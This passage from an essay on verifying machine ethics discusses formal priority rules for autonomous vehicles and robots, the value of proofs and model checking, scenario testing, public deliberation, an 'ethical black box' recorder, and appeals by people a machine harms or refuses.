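The argument about safety holds where engineers can design the system so that the hard choice never arises, but it fails for the aircraft that has lost its brakes. That aircraft will hit something, and a program without explicit priorities will still favour some outcomes over others, perhaps only because of the order in which its plans appear. Bonnemains and colleagues give the similar example of a rescue robot that has to decide which earthquake victims to help first. In such cases, writing the priorities down makes them easier to criticise, and it doesn't require calling the machine a moral agent.

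The risk of marginalising other people's values is more serious, because every car a company sells may use the same ranking and so repeat the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. Bonnemains and colleagues also reject the claim that a machine could be "more ethical" than a person, since that would require a single scale for ethical considerations, which rarely exists in real life. They would prefer a machine to use formal theories to show a human operator the arguments for and against each option under several theories, including some that the operator had not considered. This could help people keep the habit of deciding, but only when they have time to read the arguments.

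There is a stronger reply to the criticism when machines are very capable. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements. If that is right, engineers cannot design the hard choices away, because they cannot foresee what the machine will do. But a finite list of concerns would then be a poor specification for such a machine, so the argument supports the need for verification while also making it harder.

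### What a proof contributes

Proofs are still worth having, partly because formal rules show exactly where people disagree. In the drone example, double effect permits destroying the launcher only because Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that the factory's safety outweighs harm to people. A reader who rejects this assumption can delete one line and recalculate. The theory then forbids both options, which suggests that double effect, as written, is a poor guide for that drone. People debating whether the drone "respects human life" would have taken much longer to reach this conclusion, if they reached it at all.

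Within its assumptions, a proof also guarantees that a program follows its own stated policy. Departures from policy are common enough to matter. Model checking exposed the aircraft that steered back towards an oncoming intruder and the one that kept an outdated fuel reading. Neither fault came from bad ethical values, so ethical debate would not have found them. Once engineers have ruled out such faults, critics can concentrate on the policy.

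The rules for doctors and pilots are also incomplete, but they work because the people who follow them have common sense, and because colleagues, courts and licensing bodies deal with professionals who go wrong. Society's trust in these professionals therefore supports trust in verified machines less than it seems to. A fair comparison would include the institutions around both the machine and the professional.

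### Further evidence of adequacy

Scenario tests are the easiest evidence to collect. If reviewers draw 300 situations at random from those the machine will meet and approve of its conduct in all of them, they can be 95% confident that they would object in less than about 1% of the situations it will meet. A random sample will contain hardly any emergencies, so reviewers have to add those by hand. The reviewers should not be the people who wrote the rules, because a nurse or a cemetery keeper will think of cases that an engineer won't.

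Public deliberation addresses the contested choices that tests cannot settle. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis criticised program verification, arguing that mathematicians trust a theorem after many colleagues have read its proof, but nobody wants to read long, boring proofs about programs. Their objection matters less now that software checks the proofs. It applies much more strongly to ethical specifications, because no software can check whether a ranking is acceptable. Rankings are short, and a citizens' panel could read an Ethan policy in a minute. The panel would also need a list of what the machine would do under that policy, like the one suggested for the smart home's residents.

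Monitoring provides evidence once the machine is in use. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores the internal states of the machine's ethical reasoning. After the cemetery landing, it would show that the planner had labelled the site an empty field and that the agent had then ranked its plans correctly, so investigators could quickly trace the fault to the label. The recorder would also hold private information about the people around the machine, so somebody has to decide what it records and who may see it.

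People harmed or refused by a machine also need a way to appeal. A patient in the rehabilitation centre who was denied a meal could complain that the robot misapplied its rule or that the rule is unfair. Reviewers could settle the first complaint quickly using the robot's recorded beliefs and the proof. The second needs a person with the authority to change the rule. If that appeal succeeds, the rule should change for every robot that uses it, after engineers have verified the new version.
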